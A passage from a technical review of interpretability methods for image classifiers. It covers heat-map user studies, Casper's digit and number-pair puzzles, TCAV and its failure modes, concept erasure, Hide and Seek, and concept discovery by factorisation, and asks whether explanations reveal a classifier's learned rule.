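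The maps for the digit classifier are less clear than the average suggests. About two in five of the top patches lay on the garment, nearly twice its share of the canvas, so a reader with a single map might be unsure which object the classifier had to name. The maps also come from classifiers whose weights had been changed. Accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points, so the classifiers probably work much as they did before, but a team that is not allowed to alter a deployed model would need another method. Before the change, the clothing classifier was already accurate, but its map had 65.8 per cent of its top patches on the digit and 4.6 per cent on the garment, so a reader who trusted the map would have named the wrong task.

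Even a perfect map of this kind would show only where the evidence is. It would mark the digit for a classifier that detected closed loops and also for one that separated thick strokes from thin. Concepts such as "loop" or "thick stroke" might tell these classifiers apart, but Yoshikawa and colleagues' method does not cover concept-based explanations. Yang and Kim tested the concept "dog" only as a whole, so their result does not show whether TCAV could distinguish a network that recognises dogs by their fur from one that uses their outline.

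Both experiments are also easier than a real investigation because the class names are correct. Anyone who sees a classifier output "bedroom" already has a good idea of its task. Explanations would be more useful where the names are wrong or missing.

### A class filled with the wrong pictures

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, studied a case in which a classifier's name did not match the task it had learned. The intended task was to detect whether a photograph shows a train or a bus. They collected 3,400 photographs, half of them with a train or a bus, and trained one network on 3,000 of these. They trained a second network on 3,000 photographs from another collection of 3,400, in which the pictures labelled as positive showed cars, vans or trucks but no trains or buses. This error could happen if somebody collected pictures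 from a similar or broader category. The second network was in effect a car detector labelled as a train and bus detector. The two training sets had no positive pictures in common, so this is a looser comparison than BAM, but the question for the reader is the same.

The researchers recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one who misunderstood the directions. Each participant saw 32 example pictures with both networks' answers and confidence. Half of the examples showed no train or bus, and half of those showed a car. Participants then judged which network was more likely to be right about 12 new pictures, and answered three questions about which network to deploy at a station.

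Some participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Others saw an artificial "oracle" map, which the researchers drew by simple rules so that it would point to the right answer. If the network reported a train or bus, for instance, the oracle map highlighted a vehicle in the picture, if there was one. The maps accompanied either the examples alone or the examples and the questions. Participants without any map chose correctly 67.8 per cent of the time. The results with maps were:

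| Heat map | Shown with examples only | Shown with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these differs significantly from 67.8 per cent after correction for multiple comparisons. The result closest to significance is a drop among participants who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083). With about six people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

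The written answers are closer to task recovery. When asked how the networks differed, one of the six participants without maps mentioned the errors on cars or other vehicles, as did three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps and five of the 12 with oracle maps. One participant with Grad-CAM maps described the difference exactly, writing that "model A finds all cars, not just bus and trains". Others with Grad-CAM maps thought this network paid more attention to the background or relied on large front windows.

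There was therefore no sign that the real heat maps helped people notice the mistake, even though the researchers had chosen an extreme case to make it easy. The oracle maps may have helped, but more than half of the people who saw them still missed it. Part of the difficulty is that a heat map highlighting a car is not surprising in itself. It becomes a clue only when the reader notices that the network answered "train or bus" for a picture containing neither, and the reader can notice that without a heat map. An explanation that named the concept "car" would show the problem more directly. Im and colleagues did not test one but suggest it as future work.

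Maps may have distracted people from simple patterns. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change the correctly trained network's output. When the network had detected no train or bus, blurring did not make it detect one. Five of the six participants without maps described this pattern, compared with three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps.

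### A secret rule for handwritten digits

*Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reviews two puzzles that Casper set in 2023, in which the classes had no meaningful names. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a network performs from its weights and activations. Casper had noticed that researchers in this field usually chose the networks and tasks they explained, so he wanted a test that they could not choose. For each puzzle, he invented a rule, labelled data with it, trained a network on the labels and published the network. Contestants had to recover the rule.

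The first puzzle used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Casper's rule put about half of them in class 0 and the rest in class 1, and a small convolutional network learned the labels. Contestants had the pictures and the network but not the labels. As hints, Casper told them that there were two classes, that the network was right on 95.58 per cent of test pictures, that one sentence could describe the rule, and that a certain picture of a handwritten 1 might help.

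Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it. They began with the 200 activations that each picture produces in the network's last hidden layer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce these to two numbers per picture while keeping about 90 per cent of the variation. When they plotted the pictures as points, the points formed a V. The pictures that the network put in class 0 lay at the corner, and those it put in class 1 lay along the two arms. Class 1 therefore seemed to contain two different kinds of picture, and class 0 everything else.

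Next they generated an artificial picture for each neuron that would activate it strongly. Most of the clear results were of two types, a shape like a 1 and the photographic negative of that shape. Neurons of the first type pushed pictures along one arm of the V, and neurons of the second type pushed them along the other. They then added Casper's hint picture to the plot, and it was the outermost point on the first arm. The outermost picture on the second arm was a zero, which gave them no useful clue. But when they plotted the negative of the hint picture, it lined up with the second arm.

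It remained to find a formula, which took some trial and error. Let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i in a picture, from 0 to 1, and hᵢ the brightness of the same pixel in the hint picture. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn settled on

s(x) = Σ xᵢ(hᵢ − ½)

which is high for pictures that resemble the hint and low for pictures that resemble its negative. If s(x) lies between two cut-off values the picture belongs to class 0, and otherwise to class 1. This rule gave the same answer as the network for 96.2 per cent of pictures.

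Casper had used a different formula. He measured the distance d(x) = Σ |xᵢ − hᵢ| between each picture and the hint, and put pictures at a medium distance in class 0 and pictures at a small or large distance in class 1. The two rules are nearly the same. If every pixel of the hint is either fully black or fully white, then

d(x) = Σ hᵢ − 2s(x)

so the distance is a constant minus twice the similarity, and a middle band of one is a middle band of the other. Handwritten digits have some grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, which is why the match is close but not exact.

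### Checking the answer

Casper confirmed the rule, and the two researchers had also tested their account of the network by intervening on it. They had sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. If this sorting was right, switching off one group of detectors should disrupt the network's answers only for the pictures that group responds to.

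The researchers first tried to switch neurons off by setting their activations to zero, but almost every picture moved to class 1. The detectors for the negative had a resting contribution below zero, so setting them to zero had the same effect as a detection. The researchers then set each neuron to its lowest activation for any picture in the collection. With the detectors for the negative switched off, the network did no better than chance on pictures resembling the negative, while its performance on pictures resembling the 1 hardly changed. Switching off the other group had the opposite effect.

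The researchers also used causal scrubbing, a stricter test. If a hypothesis implies that two pictures are equivalent for a neuron, swapping the neuron's activations between them should not change the network's answers. They gave the idle neurons activations from random pictures. For each detector, they used activations from other pictures that should leave it inactive, or that should activate it to a similar degree. With all these replacements made at once, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's answers stayed the same. The hypothesis therefore accounts for most of what the network does, but the remaining answers depend on something else.

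This is the clearest case of task recovery among these experiments, since the solvers stated the rule rather than just choosing it from a list. It took the two of them about 24 working hours, plus a few days for the tests and the write-up. Casper reports that several other people who tried one or both puzzles got stuck. He regrets the fourth hint, which revealed the picture the rule is based on. With that hint, one person found the rule by experimenting with the network's answers, without looking inside the network. Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint, but nobody can test that now.

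The solvers needed concepts to find the rule, but they also had to see how the concepts combined. The pictures generated for the neurons supplied two concepts, "looks like a 1" and "looks like the negative of a 1". An explanation that reported only the first as important for class 1 would wrongly suggest a detector for the digit 1. About 17,000 of the pictures in class 1 are there because they resemble the hint, and about 14,000 because they resemble its negative. A method that measured how often greater resemblance to the hint favours class 1 would therefore probably give a figure of around 55 per cent, which looks like no effect.

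### A rule that the network did not learn

The second puzzle shows a limit on any explanation of a trained network, although it involved no pictures or concepts. Casper wrote a secret program that assigned pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 to class 0 or 1. The program compares the square of each number with a multiple of the other's square root. It also raises the first number to the power 1.5, drops the decimals and takes the remainder after division by 8. It then adds up points from these steps and checks whether the total is negative. Casper trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in language models, on half of the 12,769 pairs. It classified 97.27 per cent of the other pairs correctly.

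Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing like this program in the network. According to their analysis, the network has learned two tables of values for the numbers. Each number in a pair contributes a separate amount to each of two scores, and the network answers class 1 if both scores exceed their thresholds. This simple account reproduces 91.5 per cent of the network's answers. In a causal-scrubbing test of the claim that only the two scores matter, about 94 per cent of answers remained correct, compared with 98.6 per cent for the intact network.

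The solvers concluded that the network had mostly memorised its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the remaining pairs from their neighbours. They did not submit Casper's program and argued that nobody could feasibly recover it from the network, because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk", but would have liked an explanation of why the network's errors cluster near the curved boundaries between the classes. He also treats the result as evidence against the hope that networks generally contain neat, readable programs.

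This argument is not a proof, since failing to find a program in a network does not show that it isn't there. But if the solvers are right, the labelling rule and the learned rule differ here, even though they agree on 98.6 per cent of all pairs. A faithful explanation would describe the two tables, and many programs other than Casper's would fit those tables equally well. The number-pair network was more accurate than the digit network, even though only the digit network had learned something close to its labelling rule. The digit network's labelling rule was easy for a network to learn because s(x) is a weighted sum of pixels, and layers compute weighted sums.

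### Scoring against the labelling rule

A benchmark that scores explanations on whether they name the labelling rule can therefore give a wrong explanation a high score. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) reports scores of this kind for FLUENT, a method that explains a prediction by selecting a rule stated in concepts. The evaluation covers 12 networks and uses 300 computer-generated test pictures and 600 pictures of bees. FLUENT selected the correct rule more often for some networks than for others, and its success rate also depended on the predicted class and on how well it detected the concepts.

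One of the networks, a ResNet-50, classified only 39.0 per cent of the generated pictures correctly, yet the rules that FLUENT selected for it implied the correct class for 85.3 per cent. So on at least 46 per cent of the pictures, the rule implied the correct class but the network gave a different one. In those cases the rule describes the correct classification and cannot be the reason for the network's output. For the nine networks that were at least 90 per cent accurate, the two figures differ by at most 0.7 points. But a network that uses a shortcut can be just as accurate, so close agreement does not show that the network uses the selected rule.

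The 12 networks differ in architecture but not in task, so the study does not test whether FLUENT can tell tasks apart. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained classifiers for different tasks on the same images and counted how often concept-level explanations identify each one's task. Researchers could do this with Hermann and Lampinen's images, labelled by shape, texture or colour. They could train, say, 20 networks for each of the three tasks, then ask people to name each network's task from its explanation alone. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and comparing networks trained for the same task would show how much explanations vary within a task.

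## Testing concepts that the investigator names

An investigator who suspects that a classifier relies on a certain concept can test for it directly. The best-known method is TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV did best in Yang and Kim's comparison of an object classifier with a scene classifier, where knowing the object did not help predict the scene. Shortcuts are harder to test for, because a shortcut by definition tends to appear together with the intended target.

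### How TCAV works

Suppose the investigator wants to know whether a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes. They collect pictures of striped things, and random pictures for comparison. Neither set has to come from the training data, and in one of the paper's examples, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. They choose one layer of the network and record the activations each picture produces there. If the layer has m activations, each picture becomes a point in m-dimensional space.

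A linear separator then learns a flat boundary between the activations of the striped pictures and those of the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, has length 1 and points at right angles to this boundary, toward the striped side. Moving a picture's activations along v makes them more like the activations of striped pictures.

The next step connects the concept to the class. Let a be the activations of a picture x at the chosen layer, and h(a) the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Its product with the CAV,

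S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

is called the directional derivative. It measures how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move a tiny distance towards "striped". Many attribution maps use the same kind of rate for single pixels.

The TCAV score is the share of pictures of the class for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. A score well below 0.5 means the concept usually counts against the class. Only the sign of S(x) matters, so a value of 0.001 has the same weight as a value of 10.

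Any two sets of pictures produce a vector and a score, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of the widely used network GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test eliminated it. Other researchers compare the score with those of random CAVs, which separate one set of random pictures from another, instead of assuming that an irrelevant concept would score 0.5.

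Kim and colleagues found high scores for "red" in fire engines and for "arms" in dumbbells. They also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. One type of aneurysm had a fairly high score for level 1, although doctors associate it with a higher level. This result fits the network's errors, because it often mistook level 1 for level 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. No one had independent knowledge of the learned rule in any of these cases.

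### Pictures with captions

In a controlled experiment in the same paper, Kim and colleagues wrote a caption into each of their pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. If every caption names the class, a network can learn to recognise the word, the object or both. In noisier versions of the data, the team replaced some captions with random words such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on data with a different noise level.

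Kim and colleagues tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether they relied on the image or the caption. A network that recognises cabs by sight should still do well, while one that depends on the caption should do badly. They call the result an approximated ground truth. High accuracy on this test shows that a network can recognise a cab by sight, but not whether it would follow the image or the caption when the two conflict. Pictures of cabs captioned "cucumber" would test that.

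The team then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class, the object and the caption. The concept pictures for the object showed the class itself, and those for the caption showed it surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels. Judging by accuracy, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption when they classified cabs, and the TCAV score for the object was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the object.

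The researchers also tested whether people could tell from attribution maps which cue mattered more to a network, the object or the caption. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used the networks trained with 0 and 100 per cent noise. Each worker saw maps for one network, made by two attribution methods for all three classes. For each combination of method and class, workers looked at four pictures with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. Workers identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

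This is good evidence against the maps but weaker evidence for TCAV. The researchers read the TCAV scores themselves, already knowing which two cues the networks might be using. Nobody gave the scores to a second group of workers and asked them the same questions. The experiment also covered only four networks and three classes, too few to estimate a recovery rate or a false-alarm rate.

### A failure worked by hand

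A very small network shows how TCAV can go wrong. The layer being tested has two activations, o for an object and b for a background, each 1 if the thing is present and 0 if not. The class score is 3b, so the classifier ignores the object. The gradient of the score with respect to (o, b) is (0, 3) for every picture.

The investigator wants to test the concept "object". In all of their concept pictures the object appears against the same background, so the activations are (1, 1). The random pictures contain neither, so theirs are (0, 0). The boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two points runs at right angles to the line joining them, which gives v = (1, 1)/√2. The directional derivative is

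(0, 3) · (1, 1)/√2 = 3/√2 ≈ 2.12

for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1. The investigator would conclude that the classifier relies on the object.

Now suppose the object appears with and without the background in the concept pictures, and the background appears in half of the random pictures. The separator can no longer use the background, so v = (1, 0) and the derivative is 0. The table adds a second classifier, with score 3o, that does rely on the object.

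| Concept pictures | CAV for "object" | Derivative if score is 3b | Derivative if score is 3o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object always with the background | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Object with and without the background | (1, 0) | 0 | 3 |

With the first set of pictures, the results for the two classifiers are identical, so TCAV can't reveal which of them the investigator has. The separator's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because it classifies its own pictures perfectly.

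The significance test doesn't catch this error, because it redraws only the random pictures. A background that all the concept pictures share therefore affects every run in the same way. Even a slight imbalance can produce a significant score. Suppose 30 of 50 concept pictures contain the background, and each random picture has an even chance of containing it. In a common variant of the method, v is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. In that case, v points slightly towards the background whenever fewer than 30 of the 50 random pictures contain it, which happens in about nine runs out of ten. In each of these runs the derivative is small but positive for every picture, so the score is 1. The average score over 500 runs is about 0.9, which easily passes the test.

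### CAVs trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for this problem in a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. They chose 148 object concepts, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each one, they trained a linear separator on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. The separators classified new pictures correctly 81 per cent of the time on average.

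For each concept, the researchers then built a second separator without using any pictures of the object. For "horse", they ran the first separator on further pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They used these false positives as the concept pictures for the second separator, which distinguished real horse pictures from others almost as well as the first. Over all 148 concepts, the average accuracy of the second separators was 74 per cent.

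The two kinds of CAV also point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

These figures don't prove that the first CAVs mostly capture backgrounds, because some false positives for "horse" may be cows, and a separator that learns the shape of cows has learned something about horses too. To address this, the researchers ran a second test in which they cut the objects out of the test pictures and put them on random backgrounds from pictures without the concept. Accuracy fell from 83 per cent to 55 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Such pictures look unnatural, which could explain part of the drop, but the separators clearly depend heavily on what surrounds an object.

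The researchers also tried to build better CAVs. One approach trains the separator to match the object's outline and gives each channel the same weight everywhere in the picture. It reached 61 per cent on the random backgrounds, the highest of any method, but only 73 per cent on ordinary pictures. No method in the comparison produced a CAV that captured only its concept.

Even so, the faulty CAVs contain some information. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the scores were about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes. TCAV can thus distinguish dog-related classes from others, but this is not enough to detect shortcuts. For the wolf classifier, a CAV for "wolf" could contain a good deal of information about snow, because wolves in ordinary photographs often stand on it. A classifier that detects only snow could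 then get a high score for "wolf", and its makers could wrongly conclude that it recognizes wolves.

The study examined how well CAVs represent their concepts. It did not build a known rule into the ResNet-50 and check whether TCAV recovered it, so it cannot show how often a faulty CAV leads to a wrong conclusion about a classifier.

### Layers, associations and positions

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) come closer to a test with a known answer. They built Elements, which generates pictures containing several simple shapes, and could set the colour, texture, size and position of each shape. They used these pictures and ordinary photographs to study three properties of CAVs.

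The first property concerns layers. An investigator has to choose a layer, and would like the answer to be the same for all of them. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of one layer into the activations a₂ of a later layer. Two CAVs v₁ and v₂ for the same concept are equivalent if

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

for every picture. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats itself at intervals of exactly v₁. A real network is very unlikely to have this form. In practice the CAVs for "striped" in two layers of a ResNet-50 were not equivalent, even after the team had adjusted one of them to fit the other as well as possible.

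TCAV scores for the same concept and class can contradict each other between layers. In one network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" counted in favour of the class for solid red squares in one layer and against it in the next. Both layers contained clear information about shapes, since the separators for shapes were over 93 per cent accurate in each.

To measure how common this is, the team calculated the share of layers in which a concept's score lies above that of random CAVs, then converted it to a scale from 0 (layers evenly split) to 1 (all layers agree). The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Most results were consistent, but 23 per cent of the combinations of concept and class in Elements, and 14 per cent in ImageNet, had a value of 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result to the rest. An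 investigator who tests a single layer cannot detect this inconsistency.

The second property is entanglement, the problem in the worked example. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on versions of Elements that differed only in the link between red and triangles. In the first version, all colours, shapes and textures were combined equally often. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they could have other colours too. They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. In the second, "red" had a high score as well.

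Nicolson and colleagues regard this as a false alarm. They consider it unlikely that the network uses colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. But a network that detected stripes on any shape that was triangular or red would also classify all of these pictures correctly, so the result does not rule out every rule that involves red. Such a network would make no mistakes on pictures that follow the second version's rules, because every red shape in them is a triangle. Its rule differs from "striped triangle" only for striped red squares and circles. Testing the network on pictures of these would have shown whether TCAV's result was a false alarm or reflected a real shortcut.

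The third property is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the picture. A CAV learned from pictures with stripes on the left represents "stripes on the left", so an investigator who thinks of it as "stripes" may misinterpret the results. In a convolutional network, each part of the CAV belongs to a position in the picture. To check for this problem, the team suggests measuring the vector's length at each position and drawing the result as a map. Investigators can also use this property to test whether a network treats parts of the picture differently. For a class of striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores of CAVs for the right side often did not differ from those of random CAVs. This correctly showed that the network treats the two sides differently.

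The team then applied its advice to a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer, in photographs. It tested 12 clinical concepts and three possible shortcuts (dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture). The separators for clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate with random comparison pictures, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate with pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. The team concluded that entangled concepts made the results impossible to interpret, and that the choice of comparison pictures can substantially change what a CAV means.

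### One classifier, two probe sets

The problem extends to the choice of photographs as a whole. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same network with two different probe sets. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 photographs, and Pascal, with 10,103. People had already labelled the objects in both.

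The team first used a simple method that predicts the network's answers from the objects in each picture. With the ADE20k dataset, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the Pascal dataset, they were plaything and road. The same network therefore seems sensible under the first explanation and faulty under the second.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed CAVs for 32 concepts from each probe set, ADE20k and Pascal. Both CAVs for a concept detected it well, but their cosine similarity averaged only about 0.08, so they were almost at right angles. The researchers suspect that differences between the probe sets are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal photographs and 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. The researchers compared the vectors but not the resulting TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show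 how often changing the probe set would change an investigator's conclusion.

They also question whether some concepts can be part of the learned rule. The scene classifier recognised "bathroom" more reliably than the linear separators the team trained recognised "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub". A network that detects bathtubs poorly probably does not use them to recognise bathrooms, even if the two appear together in the probe set. The researchers recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

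They also recommend choosing a probe set that resembles the training pictures. This is sensible for most purposes, but it can hide a shortcut, as with the circles on blue and squares on green. To separate "wolf" from "snow", the probe set needs photographs in the same style that show wolves on grass and snow without wolves. An investigator has to know about the snow to include them.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

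A positive derivative shows that a little more of a concept would raise the class score, but not that the classifier needs the concept or that the concept alone would be enough for its answer. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) addresses these questions by removing concepts from a picture's activations and observing whether the predicted class changes.

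They look for two kinds of explanation, neither of which may contain superfluous concepts. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that keeps the class the same even if all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the class while everything else remains. If a classifier recognises a bird by either its beak or its wings, the abductive explanations are {beak} and {wings}. The contrastive explanation is the pair {beak, wings}, which a test that removes one part at a time would miss.

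The concepts come from a list of 150 to 300 words. Canizales and colleagues turn each word into a vector with CLIP, the network trained on pictures and text, and use a linear map to translate between CLIP's activations and those of the classifier. This avoids collecting concept pictures. One of their three erasure methods replaces the activations z with

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept vectors, G is CᵀC, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists for every matrix. The list t contains each concept's desired strength, which is 0 for concepts to be erased and the original strength for the others. The formula makes the smallest change to z that produces these strengths.

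The small network with the score 3b illustrates the improvement. A picture with the object and the background has activations (1, 1) and a score of 3. If "object" is the only concept on the list, and its vector is the faulty (1, 1)/√2, erasing it leaves (0, 0). The score drops to 0, so the object wrongly appears to be necessary. If "background" is also listed, with the vector (0, 1), the formula must keep the background's strength at 1. Erasing the object then gives (−1, 1), and the score remains 3. The method correctly finds that the classifier doesn't need the object, despite the faulty vector, but only because somebody listed the background. The erasure also produces an object activation of −1, which no real picture has, and a larger network might respond to such values in unexpected ways.

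Testing every combination of 300 concepts is impossible because there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The researchers therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer. Under this assumption, one run of the final part of the network is enough to check a set of concepts. The assumption fails if a concept counts against the class, and the researchers support it only with empirical evidence.

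The researchers tested five classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite images. For each classifier, they explained a group of pictures it classified correctly, such as cars, and a group it misclassified in the same way. A single picture often had hundreds of explanations, and in one case the average was about 1,600. Yet in most groups, ten or fewer explanations covered all the pictures. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more pictures than longer ones did. When the researchers split a group in half, the most common explanations tended to appear in both halves.

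None of the classifiers contained a planted cue, so nobody knows whether these explanations are correct. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, judge whether each concept was relevant to the class. Most explanations contained relevant concepts, but some common explanations did not. One for satellite images of crops was the single concept "fairy", and one for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". A strange concept could reflect a real shortcut, a poor concept vector or a fault in the translation to CLIP and back, and the researchers had no way to tell which. They suggest that the linear maps may explain why one type of network had less plausible results than the others.

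### Hiding a concept in the picture

*Hide and Seek* tests a concept without using the classifier's internal activations. The investigator types in a concept, such as "smiling". SigLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, selects the 50 pictures that best fit the concept and finds the patches that show it, usually about 7 per cent of a picture. The method then hides these patches and records how much the probability of the class falls. It can blur the patches, blacken them, shift their colours or use several other techniques, and it uses whichever removes the most of the concept, as measured by SigLIP. The importance of the concept is the average fall over the 50 pictures divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so that erratic results count for less.

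The paper compares the method with TCAV on two image collections, one of faces, with 26 concepts and the classes "attractive" and "male", and one of everyday scenes, with 103 concepts and 20 classes. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's results and reference values, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Network | Faces: TCAV | Faces: Hide and Seek | Scenes: TCAV | Scenes: Hide and Seek |
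|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.319 | 0.615 | 0.030 | 0.315 |
| ViT | 0.213 | 0.507 | 0.085 | 0.342 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.192 | 0.421 | 0.117 | 0.257 |

Post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which imitate a classifier with a simpler model based on concepts, reached between 0.02 and 0.29.

To obtain the reference values that the paper calls "ground truth", the researchers blackened the region that shows a concept and measured how much the probability of the class changed, on average over 100 pictures. The regions came from existing outlines for the faces and from a separate program for the scenes. The values therefore do not come from a planted rule, and the procedure is nearly the same as *Hide and Seek* itself, which may favour the method. The paper mentions this objection and refers to a further experiment meant to answer it. TCAV measures the effect of a slightly stronger concept and counts only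 the direction of that effect, so its ranking could differ even if it were correct. The comparison shows that TCAV poorly predicts what happens when a region disappears, but it does not show which method would identify the learned rule more often. The correlations of *Hide and Seek* for everyday scenes are also low, even though the reference is so similar to the method.

The same team planted coloured blocks in its training pictures. That test is better in this respect because the researchers controlled the cue, although the method did not name the block.

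*Hide and Seek* also can't test concepts that have no specific location in the picture, such as lighting. This rules out shortcuts like the tint that Dembinsky and colleagues applied to whole pictures and the brightness that Clark and colleagues manipulated. TCAV can test these concepts, since an investigator can collect bright and dark pictures as easily as striped ones.

### Concepts missing from the list

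With all of these methods, the investigator can recover the learned rule only if the concepts it uses are on the list. Someone who tests the wolf classifier for "fur", "ears" and "snout" will not find out about the snow. They may even get a wrong answer, because a listed concept that often accompanies the missing one can take its place, as the object did in the small network. Low scores for every concept are more informative because they suggest that the list is incomplete, but they don't show what is missing.

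Methods that turn words into vectors make it easy to test a long list of concepts, but testing more concepts produces more false alarms. Kim and colleagues require a p-value below half the usual threshold, or 0.025 if that threshold is 0.05. Seven or eight of 300 irrelevant concepts would still pass by chance. An investigator can set a stricter threshold, but that doesn't remove false alarms from entangled concepts, because those are not due to chance.

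People also find long lists of concepts hard to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts appeared in a picture and then predict the network's answer from an explanation based on those concepts. Participants recognised 72 per cent of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, but only 57 per cent when it had 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

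A longer list of concepts helps only if the learned rule is made up of concepts that somebody would think to name. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed the concept "looks like the photographic negative of a 1" to solve Casper's handwritten-digit puzzle. That concept is unlikely to appear in any general vocabulary, and they found it by generating pictures that strongly activated the network's neurons.

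## Discovering concepts without naming them first

Concept discovery methods automate searches like the one that led Heimersheim and Hobbhahn to the photographic negative of a 1. Such a method could reveal that the wolf classifier relies on snow even if nobody had thought to test for it. But a person still has to name the patterns that the algorithm finds in the activations, and a pattern may mix several properties or match no property that people have a name for.

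### From image regions to directions

The investigator runs the classifier on a set of pictures, often from a single class, and records each region's activations at a chosen layer. The regions may be positions in a convolutional layer or pieces cut out by a segmentation program. An algorithm then searches for a small number of directions from which it can approximately rebuild all these activations. For each direction, the investigator looks at the regions whose activations lie furthest along it and names the concept if the regions have something in common. The investigator also computes a score to estimate how much each direction contributes to the classifier's prediction of the class.

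*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) traces the development of these methods, which differ mainly in how they find the directions. ACE cuts pictures into segments at several scales and groups the segments' activations by k-means clustering, so every segment belongs to exactly one concept. ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each region as a sum of concepts in varying, non-negative amounts. MCD represents a concept by several directions at once. Some recent methods use sparse autoencoders, networks that convert activations into a list of concept amounts, most of them zero, and then reconstruct the activations from that list.

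### A factorisation by hand

Let A be a table with one row per region and one column per activation. NMF looks for two tables U and V without negative entries such that

A ≈ UV

Each row of V is a concept direction, and each row of U lists the amounts of the concepts in one region. Suppose a layer has three activations, and an investigator has recorded four regions from photographs of wolves. The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) rebuild them exactly:

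| Region | Activations (row of A) | Amount of (2, 1, 0) | Amount of (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Fur | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Edge of the animal | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Dense fur | (0, 3, 6) | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the classifier averages the activations over the four regions and computes the wolf score with the weights (1, 1, −½). One unit of the snow direction adds 2 + 1 = 3 to the score, and one unit of the fur direction adds 1 − 1 = 0. The regions average 0.75 units of snow and 1.25 units of fur, so snow contributes 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 and fur contributes nothing. ICE calculates importance this way. An investigator who looked at the example regions would correctly conclude that the classifier relies on snow.

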